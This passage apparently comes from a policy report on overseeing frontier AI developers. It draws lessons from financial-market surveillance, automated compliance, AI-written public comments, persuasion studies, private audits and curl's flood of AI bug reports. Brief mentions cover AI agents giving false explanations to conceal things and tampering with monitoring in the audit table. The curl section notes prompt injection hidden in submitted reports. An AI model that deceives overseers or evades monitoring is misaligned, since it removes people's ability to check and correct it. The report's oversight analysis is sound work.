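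The study covered about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 or so largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. It counted a race when at least two firms tried to act on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. In a typical race, some firms might try to buy at an out-of-date price while the seller tried to cancel the offer.

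Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, which most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins and losses. An average race was worth only about half a tick (the smallest amount by which a price can change), but the study estimated that a market design without races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent. It also estimated that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year.

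The worldwide figure is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules. The counts are much more reliable because they come directly from the exchange's records. Three researchers obtained them without matching the traders' speed or understanding their algorithms. Their work is a good example of how regulators can have enough capability to oversee firms without having as much as the firms do, although the FCA published the results more than four years after the trades.

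Reading the source code would not have answered the same question, because a race depends on how several firms' programs interact. But message data can't show what an algorithm would do in a situation that has not arisen, and the CFTC had wanted the code partly to understand such risks.

### The FCA's AI agents

The FCA now wants AI to do some of the monitoring. In June 2026 its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was exploring an AI agent as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where financial firms trade with each other. In October Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, announced that the FCA intended to become an "agentic regulator". According to National Law Review, the first responder will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their transactions. It will draw on datasets that receive a billion rows a day.

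That is about the same daily volume as MIDAS began collecting in 2013, and far less than the CAT receives. An agent could also investigate the warnings that monitoring software produces, which would be new. If such software wrongly flagged one row in 10 million, the FCA would get 100 false alarms a day, which would take staff 50 hours to check at half an hour each. An agent could gather the relevant records and dismiss the obvious mistakes, leaving people more time for the difficult cases.

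The FCA has more work than it can do. The FCA (2025) called it "simply not feasible" to pursue every concern about the 42,000 firms it regulated. From 2028 it will also supervise about 60,000 legal and accounting businesses for compliance with money laundering rules, and it is building AI tools for that too. Rathi wants human specialists to keep making the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

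Rathi's speech and National Law Review's account describe the aims of the first responder but give no measured results. Useful results would include how many real abuses it found, what share of its alerts were false, how long after a suspicious trade a human reviewed it, and how many known abuses it missed in a test. Without such figures, the FCA's plan is evidence only that a well-equipped regulator expects AI to help.

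The plan also depends on reporting rules made long before the agents existed. Since 2018 British firms have had to report each transaction in a standard form, originally with 65 fields, by the end of the next working day. An agent can compare 9,000 firms because they all report the same details.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Financial regulators required exchanges and brokers to keep standard records and analyzed them later, rather than trying to match the traders' speed. This approach was expensive and slow, and it worked better for explaining past events than for preventing new ones. For frontier AI, regulators would first have to create such records.

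AI companies have no common format for recording what their agents do. A basic record might include the time of each action, the exact model, the instruction it received, the tool it used and an identifier linking the action to the rest of the task. A shared identifier would have made METR's work much easier in the Hugging Face investigation, where it had to match messages on the agents' board with separate transcripts to check that its evidence was nearly complete.

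AI labor makes a common format less important than it was in 2010, because a language model can translate between different companies' logs, but it can't supply a time or an identifier that a company never recorded. Regulators could start by requiring a few essential details like these and leave much of the format to the companies. This would also reduce the risk of another system taking 12 years to build, as the Consolidated Audit Trail did. By the time it was finished, the market was producing ten times the expected data, and AI development is changing faster than the stock market did.

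Even a modest version could be too expensive for existing AI agencies. The CAT's reduced budget for 2026 is nearly 16 times CAISI's appropriation. But exchanges and brokers pay for the CAT, and a government could likewise charge AI developers for keeping and analyzing their records. The American litigation suggests that the government should settle who pays and who controls the spending before anyone starts building the system.

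Regulators could agree on a format for records with five or ten frontier developers more easily than with hundreds of brokers. But a developer usually runs its internal agents on systems it controls and may hold the only complete logs. A stock exchange, by contrast, is separate from its traders and keeps its own copy of their orders, which they can't alter. Cloud companies and the websites that agents contact could provide some independent records, but these would cover only part of what the agents did.

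Regulators of a smaller industry also have fewer cases to compare. The FCA study counted more than two million races, while an AI regulator may have only one example of a serious failure, involving a model that no longer exists.

Misconduct is also harder to define for AI. American law has explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2011, but Coscia still argued on appeal that the definition was too vague. A regulator looking for "deception" or "loss of control" in an AI company's logs would have much less legal guidance. An agent's false explanation could be a mistake, behavior learned to please evaluators, or an attempt to conceal something. AI could flag thousands of suspicious explanations, but officials would first have to decide which ones the developer must report or prevent.

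The largest difference is that financial regulators can wait longer than AI regulators can. After the Flash Crash, exchanges canceled trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those before the fall, but nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights or the release of a pathogen. An excellent report 147 days after such a disaster could help prevent another, but it would come too late to help the victims.

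Financial markets also have automatic safeguards for harms that need an immediate response. During the crash, the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The SEC later approved automatic pauses for individual shares and required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. The pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds made some funds harder to price.

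Developers already use software to block some dangerous actions by their AI agents. Regulators could require such software, test it in advance and later examine the records of when it worked or failed, without having to watch every action as it happened. But recognizing a dangerous action, perhaps one that nobody has seen before, is harder than triggering a trading pause, which depends on a price that a computer can measure exactly.

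The dispute over Regulation AT suggests that developers will resist inspection of their weights more strongly than requests for activity records. Regulators may sensibly start with records, which can show a great deal about what AI agents have done. But records are much weaker evidence about abilities that a model has not yet used. To assess those, an AI regulator would still need to test the model itself, because it can't wait for the equivalent of a Flash Crash to provide the data.

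## How developers use AI to deal with their regulators

High-frequency traders used their computers mainly to compete with one another, but frontier developers can also use AI in dealing with their regulators. It can help them meet legal duties, argue for or against rules, and plan legal strategy. There is some evidence that AI companies already use it to meet legal duties. Evidence of its use in arguing for or against rules comes mostly from other industries and is weaker than headlines suggest. No documented case of a developer using AI to plan legal strategy has come to light, so that use is inferred from what AI can do.

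### Automated compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI systems will do many of the tasks firms do to comply with regulation, and more cheaply than people. They call this automated compliance. Some frontier developers already use AI to search their own models for weaknesses. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm 2025) cites reports that Meta would begin to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. In other industries, compliance staff say that AI tools help them, and many companies sell such tools, though sellers have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

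Besides running safety tests, AI could track changes in the law, turn legal requirements into company procedures, train employees and write to regulators. It could not guard a data center or shorten a waiting period, such as a rule that developers hold back the weights of their most advanced models for six months. Ohm adds to these limits duties that require people to deal with each other, such as board review or public consultation.

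Ohm makes the bolder claim that AI will push the cost of compliance close to zero. He reviews the EU's AI Act and concludes that AI can do part or all of the work for every burdensome duty in it. But he counts only paperwork, analysis and similar effort, and leaves out the cost of changing a product. If a law had forced OpenAI to delay Astra for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, he would not count the delay. For a frontier developer, such changes may cost far more than the paperwork.

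Ohm argues that if AI makes too many mistakes to do compliance work, those mistakes are a reason to regulate it more strictly. This is a fair point about regulation, but compliance would still be expensive in that case. A greater risk for regulators is AI that can write a complete and fluent report but can't tell that the test behind it was faulty.

Better AI can also expand a company's legal obligations. Ohm describes a German copyright case against LAION, a nonprofit that compiled links to billions of images. Website owners could opt out of data mining only in a "machine readable" form. The Hamburg court held that ordinary written terms of service could qualify, because language models can now read them.

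### Rules that wait for the technology

Regulating AI early may burden small firms for little benefit, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work for less than a set cost.

Their hypothetical export law would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain AI models without authorization. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that would help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. Compared with having only the internet, the model must raise the person's chance of success by 50 percent or cut the cost by 50 percent. The law would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found an automated system that met the conditions below.

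| Condition | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Wrongly includes at most 1 percent of models outside the law | If 990 models are harmless and 10 are dangerous, the system may flag about 10 harmless ones, as many as there are dangerous ones |
| Wrongly excludes at most 1 percent of models covered by the law | To show this with 95 percent confidence, it would have to identify 299 dangerous models without missing any |
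| Costs at most $10,000 per evaluation, on fair terms for every firm | The price is at most 0.1 percent of the computing cost of training a covered model |
| Produces a summary that people can easily interpret | An official can review the result |

The second condition is the hardest to meet because 299 models that help novices make pathogens would have to exist before the law takes effect, and nobody would want that. Testers could instead make many variants of a few dangerous models, but a system that recognized every variant might still miss a new kind of danger.

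The price limit may conflict with the accuracy requirements. At $20 per million output tokens, $10,000 would pay for only ten attempts at the hardest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Tests of whether a model helps novices with biology also rely heavily on human experts, whose pay would use up the money quickly.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger may bring a rule into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the compliance tools. They leave lawmakers to decide whether regulating too late or too early is the greater risk. A legislature could limit the delay by setting a date on which the rule would start anyway, but firms would then lose the guarantee of low compliance costs.

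They also expect a trigger to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because companies could expect a market for them. But some of the companies best able to build the tools would be subject to the rule, and the rule would not apply until a tool existed. Independent suppliers would have a better incentive to build them, if they could get good enough models.

Once a tool exists, a regulator could make fewer inspections of firms that use it, or presume that those firms comply unless evidence shows otherwise. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to firms that manipulate the tool or give it misleading information. To catch those firms, the regulator would still need access to their records.

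### When the two sides' systems talk

A developer could use its AI system to ask a regulator's system whether a planned test would satisfy a rule, and get an answer almost at once. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that the regulator's system could keep the company's confidential information from officials unless a dispute made it relevant. Firms could also use their systems to comment in detail on many drafts of a rule, and the regulator could use its own to analyze the comments.

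At least one American department plans to use AI to write regulations. Officials at the Department of Transportation believe that Google's Gemini can do 80 to 90 percent of the work while staff monitor "AI-to-AI interactions," according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department's general counsel wants a draft rule within 20 minutes and says it need only be "good enough." SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions agencies take with AI.

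An agency with a few dozen specialists would benefit from an AI system that answers developers' routine questions instantly. However, a developer could have its own AI rephrase a question thousands of times until the agency's system gave the answer the developer wanted. The agency could keep a record of every exchange, limit the number of questions and treat an answer as binding only after an official had signed it. Officials should also read some of the questions to learn which rules developers find unclear or are trying to avoid.

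### Mass comments before and after chatbots

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received 25 million comments (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, *DOCKET*, 2026). At one minute per comment, 260 people would have needed a year to read them all. Many came from mass campaigns whose participants submitted the same text with few or no changes. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

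This happened five years before ChatGPT, so mass deception does not require modern AI. But older campaigns relied on repeated text, which ordinary software can group, while a language model can word every message differently. Agencies can use AI to group comments by argument instead of wording, and at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments. When Spangher and colleagues tested their own system on the net neutrality comments, it found 88 percent of the links an earlier researcher had traced between comments and the FCC's responses.

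Campaigns since 2025 provide stronger evidence of false identities than of AI-written text. In June 2025, the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The consultant behind the campaign was a partner at a lobbying firm that represents the parent company of the region's gas utility.

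Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. The board rejected the proposal seven to five. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board had other reasons for caution, including a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's chief executive later denied that AI had written the letters.

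Other campaigns raise similar doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reports that ten San Francisco Bay Area residents denied sending emails that opposed clean air rules. That campaign used another platform that advertises AI. The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* describes nearly 12,000 suspicious comments among the roughly 47,000 on a 2026 proposal about American retirement savings. The suspicious comments followed five templates, which points to older methods at least as much as to AI.

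Software meant to detect AI-written text would not settle these disputes. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that paraphrasing can defeat such software and that it may wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. The paper also cites informal analyses that found little sign of AI-written text in companies' SEC filings.

None of these campaigns came from an AI developer. Federal agencies also have less reason than a local board to give in to a large number of comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the law on rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A high count may still create political pressure, especially when reporters repeat it.

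Those numbers have been easy to inflate. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim that the comment represented up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad tested this and raised one proposal's count from 310 to over a million by the next day, as they report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026). The government has since removed the question about how many people a comment represents.

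### Evidence in comments about AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups about 2.3 times as many. This is some evidence against the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information through public comments. The study did not cover private meetings or confidential filings, and it did not test whether AI had written any of the comments.

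AI could make it much easier for businesses to add sources to their comments, including irrelevant or invented ones that officials would have to check. But AI does not yet seem to write good comments by itself. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18 to 30 percent of the feedback matched points that people had raised. The models' criticism was general, cited fewer sources than people's comments did, and drew on no experience of living under the rules.

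Spangher and colleagues found that when agencies rewrote their proposals, the agencies took wording directly from comments 11 to 26 percent of the time. A developer that wants to change a rule may therefore do better with one precise comment that its lawyers improved with AI than with thousands of generic messages. Counting comments would not reveal this use of AI.

### Longer filings and more lawsuits

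Developers can also submit a lot of text during investigations. Before the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, it must let the company respond to its preliminary findings. If AI helped the company expand its response from 100 pages to 2,000, an official would need 53 hours to read it instead of less than three, assuming 400 words a page and 250 words a minute. The Commission's own AI could summarize the response in minutes, but an official who read only the summary might miss an objection that later persuades a court.

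American agencies face a related danger because courts can fault them for not answering a significant comment. An opponent could use AI to compare a final rule with every comment and list the objections the agency overlooked. The agency can run the same search before it publishes the rule. If it fixes the gaps, the opponent will have gained little, though both sides will have spent money on AI.

Cheaper legal work may also lead to more lawsuits. Ohm cites randomized experiments in which AI helped law students do typical legal tasks faster and, for most tasks, better. He puts routine compliance and complex strategic advice at opposite ends of legal work, so these results are only weak evidence that AI can plan a legal strategy. Still, a developer could ask AI to study past rulings, compare possible courts or find the cases that a small agency would struggle to defend, using a model that the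 agency's lawyers did not yet have.

### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It compared leading AI models with several groups of people in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations in total. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

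| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. After 43 of them practiced against the AI and studied its methods, it still had a 4.1-point advantage. That advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length.

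The AI's main strength seems to have been how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. Conversations with more claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

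The effects on opinion had mostly faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results do not show that AI could lobby officials successfully. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers and didn't have to defend their opinions afterward. An official may know the subject well, hear from opponents, consult colleagues and have to give written reasons. Many lobbyists also meet officials in person and have known them for years. But AI's advantage was only slightly smaller with participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less), so knowledge alone may not protect an official.

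### What cancels out and what helps both sides

When both sides use AI, much of this work gives neither a lasting advantage. If a developer's AI finds 50 objections to a rule and the agency's AI drafts 50 replies, officials are left with 50 more exchanges to check. Because a developer can afford far more AI labor than an agency, it can usually add another round of objections.

Accurate, current records save work for both developers and regulators. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* reports that regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information and that many agencies lack the resources to pursue those firms. A developer could use AI to keep its test results and incident reports up to date and in a format that the agency's software can read. The developer would spend less time answering questions, and the agency could compare reports without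 converting the data first. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual compliance will become unsustainable as AI systems grow more complex and change faster.

Well-organized records can still be false, so an agency would need to check a random sample against the original logs, much as METR checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board.

### Countermeasures against volume

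An agency can make developers benefit less from submitting large amounts of material by requiring a fixed format. It could require them to give the exact model, the test, the date, the result and the location of the raw data for each important safety claim. Developers can use AI to fill in such forms with little effort, so the usual complaint about paperwork is weaker. A short free-text section would let them report dangers that the form doesn't cover.

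Page limits force a company to put its best arguments first. Courts have long limited the length of lawyers' briefs for this reason. The persuasion study is weak evidence that length limits also reduce AI's particular advantage, though it tested live conversations, not documents that officials read at their own pace. Agencies can limit the length of a company's response in an investigation more easily than the length of public comments, because an agency that ignores a serious objection in a comment for being too long may lose in court.

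The agency can require a named executive to swear to a company's factual claims, with penalties for falsehoods. The executive then has a personal reason to check what the AI wrote, which moves some of the slow human review from the agency to the company. Sworn statements would be too intimidating for ordinary citizens who want to comment on a rule. Asking each sender to confirm an email address through a link would be less so, and it would work better than trying to verify names later, as the five replies from 172 people contacted in Los Angeles suggest. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure portal for comments.

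The strongest countermeasure is to put the burden of proof on the company. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a confusing application delays the company's own product. Frontier developers can generally release a model without approval, and a regulator that wants to stop them has to justify its decision, so prolonging the argument helps the developer.

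A law could reverse this for particular claims. For example, a developer that said its model could not help novices make a biological weapon would have to supply evidence that the agency could reproduce, and the agency could treat the claim as unproven until it did. Such a rule could keep useful models off the market just because their evidence was incomplete, and small developers would find it hardest to meet. The agency would also still have to distinguish sound safety arguments from those that are only convincing.

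## AI-assisted academics, journalists and auditors as helpers

An outside trader gave American regulators the tip that led them to Navinder Sarao. Regulators of frontier AI could get similar help from researchers, reporters, watchdog groups and private auditors, who can each examine more material with AI. An agency doesn't have to pay for this work, but its staff must spend time deciding which findings to believe.

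### Researchers, reporters and watchdogs

Academics can rerun tests that developers have published, and AI agents do this well when they have the code and data. People should probably still choose what to test, because Kirgis and colleagues saw weak research designs. Academics also face a more basic limit, which the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) describes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Researchers can buy a car, take it apart and test it, but they can't reproduce the training of the largest models in their own laboratories.

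Outsiders have one advantage over official testers because a company treats them like any other user. Criminals sometimes split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would spoil a test of whether the company notices this tactic. They also mention an early tool called stampr-AI, which checks from outside whether the model behind a commercial service has changed. An agency could use such a tool to learn that its last test results no longer apply to the product.

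AI did most of the reading in METR's investigation at OpenAI, but METR had the company's permission to be there, which most researchers and reporters lack.

Reporters often depend on leaks. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a US senator opened an investigation. A reporter can read a few hundred pages of rules without help, so obtaining the document mattered more than analyzing it. AI would be much more useful with 100,000 pages of court exhibits, which would take one person about 2,700 hours to read. It could pick out a few hundred pages for the reporter, who could check every quotation against the original.

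Watchdog groups compare what companies promise with what they do. According to Fortune, one such group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's transparency law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. AI could make this kind of comparison for every new model and quote the relevant passages, but officials would still have to decide what a disputed passage means. The Reuters and Midas Project cases show that outsiders can get a company's or a legislator's attention, but they don't show how much AI adds.

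### Private auditors

Auditors can see much more than reporters because their contracts give them access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify developers' safety claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. They also describe four levels of assurance, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
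|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
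| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 the first level was the highest anyone had achieved. An early example of that level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

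These audits would take up a much larger share of an agency's budget than of a developer's. CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 would pay for at most ten audits at the second level. If Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were about $12 billion, one such audit would have cost less than 0.01% of them. AI could lower the price by rerunning tests and comparing documents with logs, though auditors may spend the savings on more testing.

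An accurate audit of one product can also give a wrong picture of the company, because a developer has many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than its public chatbot. An audit of ChatGPT alone, for example, would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A correct audit can also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. The paper therefore recommends judging the company as a whole and letting a certificate lapse when the facts behind it change.

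Brundage and colleagues argue that governments can't do all this alone, because the work requires specialists whom most governments struggle to hire and keep, and the models change faster than public bodies usually adapt. They also think it unwise to concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution. But they don't want a purely private system, so they would have governments set minimum standards, approve auditors and punish negligent ones.

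The paper's argument about hiring is only partly convincing. Private auditors can pay more than a government, but they recruit from the same small group of people. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. If an auditing firm hired five people from AISI, the public would gain little. The paper's suggestion of training academics to audit part-time would do more, because it would bring in people whom neither auditing firms nor governments employ now. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if audits became common.

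### When the company pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, both failures of auditing, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI could make a lenient audit harder to detect, because an auditor could use it to produce a long, thorough-looking report with little effort.

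The paper's safeguards include bans on lead auditors owning shares in the company and on payment that depends on the audit's result, limits on selling the company other services, and waiting periods before people move between auditor and client. Rules in other fields often treat an audit firm's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20 percent of its income from each.

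Under these rules, auditors would still want to be hired again next year. Someone else could pay them, such as an insurer, a fund run by the regulator or an industry body that collects a levy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Because there is little evidence on how well these options work, Brundage and colleagues don't choose among them.

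Some of the best evidence on auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered on its own. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety argument.

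Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created for accountants after Enron. It would be a private nonprofit, so it could pay its staff more than a government agency could, but the government would approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. AI could make this much cheaper if the first auditor had recorded each step. The second auditor should preferably use a different AI model.

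### Licensed regulators and new laws

Hadfield would give private companies a larger role. In the regulatory markets she proposes, the government would set the results developers must achieve and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for its business. A small agency could then oversee a few regulators instead of examining every model.

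The agency would still have to know whether the regulators were achieving the required results. That is hard to judge for rare disasters, because a careless regulator might look successful for years. Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. The agency would therefore need to test some models itself and revoke a regulator's license if it missed serious problems.

Hadfield also wants to enlist customers. In 2023 she and two colleagues proposed a national registry in which developers would confidentially disclose the size of their most advanced models, the training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew about. Businesses would face penalties if they bought a model without checking that it was registered. This would spread the work of enforcement across thousands of buyers, and officials could quickly halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration.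 But buyers' checks wouldn't catch an unregistered model that its developer uses only internally.

State lawmakers have also turned to outsiders, including in Illinois with SB 315. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 resembled Hadfield's plan. It would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models and given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, a more modest California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

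A legal defense could persuade developers to accept audits voluntarily, but Brundage and colleagues warn against offering broad protection in return for shallow audits. This trade would leave the public worse off than no audits, since injured people would lose a legal remedy and learn little about the model.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor, according to AP. The accord is voluntary, so the US government's testing center can't count on seeing what the auditors find. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. An agency that sees only the summary can't check the reasoning behind it.

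### A flood of reports at curl

AI also lets outsiders send far more reports than an agency can handle. The curl project has kept unusually good records of this problem. Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works with a small security team whose other members have limited time for curl. From 2019 the project paid people who found vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit.

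| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | 15 to 16% |

The drop in 2025 came with a wave of what Stenberg calls "AI slop", plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and Stenberg's earlier posts say that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. At three people and half an hour per report, the team would have spent about 10 person-hours per real vulnerability before 2025 and about 30 in 2025.

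Several attempts to filter out the slop failed. The Linux news site LWN reports that curl asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but senders stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned senders could open new accounts. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments are complicated and a fee would keep out people with real findings. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

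By spring the slop had almost disappeared, but ending the payments may not have been the main cause. Stenberg had suspected that money attracted the bad reports, but other open-source projects that paid for reports had seen no similar rise. AI tools also improved during those months. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good.

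The better reports created a harder problem because the team had to act on them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 reported that the team had received 18 in one 24-hour period, as many as in two months two years earlier. At an hour and a half each, those 18 would take 27 hours to assess, not counting the time needed for fixes.

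An AI service from Anthropic later gave curl help that was both useful and tiring. In September an Anthropic employee used it to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, and the project released its next version two weeks early. In November the service sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The service found real problems in 41 of the 45 cases but greatly exaggerated how dangerous they were.

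### Sorting what outsiders send

An agency would learn little by asking whether AI wrote a report, since good reports now come from AI as well as bad ones. It could ask for evidence that is easy to check instead. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, and a related guide, wants a short opening paragraph written by a person and a script that reproduces the problem. For a report about an AI model, an agency could require:

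- a paragraph, in the sender's own words, on what goes wrong and whom it could harm
- the exact model, settings and date
- the prompts or script that trigger the problem
- how many times the sender tried them and how often the problem appeared.

The last item matters because AI models don't always give the same answer. If a sender says a safeguard fails in one attempt out of ten, the agency needs 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once. An automated system could run these attempts before a person reads the report. Curl similarly requires proposed code changes to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on them.

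AI could then group reports of the same problem so that an analyst reads one of them instead of 50. Many duplicates suggest that attackers could find the problem easily, but not that it is more harmful. Some senders may try to manipulate the AI by hiding instructions in their reports, so the AI that reads incoming reports should not have access to confidential files or be able to close a serious case.

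People should decide how serious the remaining reports are, because AI systems and the humans who send reports are both poor at this. People should also read a random sample of the reports the system rejected. Reports of harm that no script can reproduce, such as a whistleblower's account of a canceled safety test, need a separate channel directly to a person.

Since October 2026, the curl project has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that anyone can help assess and fix them. An AI regulator could do the same with a missing document or a misleading benchmark score, but not with a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. For ordinary weaknesses, it could send the report to the developer with a deadline and keep its analysts for cases where the developer disagrees or does nothing.

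### What outsiders need from an agency

Researchers who test safeguards often have to break a developer's terms of use, and risk losing their accounts or being sued. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbor that would protect good-faith researchers from both account suspensions and lawsuits, provided that they disclosed problems responsibly and didn't misuse what they found. Developers could promise much of this voluntarily. An agency could help by publishing testing rules for developers to adopt and by recording which companies refuse them.

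Auditors have a related problem because most are tiny compared with the companies they examine. An auditor that fears a lawsuit over a critical report may turn down the riskiest models, which need audits most. Brundage and colleagues favor limited protection for auditors too, but not so much that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when someone gets hurt.

Outsiders also lack confidential material, and an agency can't freely share what developers have given it. It could let a few vetted researchers work with the files in a secure room or send in analysis programs to run where the data is held. Anthropic and AISI have tried the second approach with a setup that protects both the model and the test questions, though only on small systems not in commercial use. For everyone else, the agency could publish safety frameworks, system cards and incident summaries in a standard format,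 along with every earlier version. Watchdog groups could then use AI to find changes without first collecting and converting the documents.

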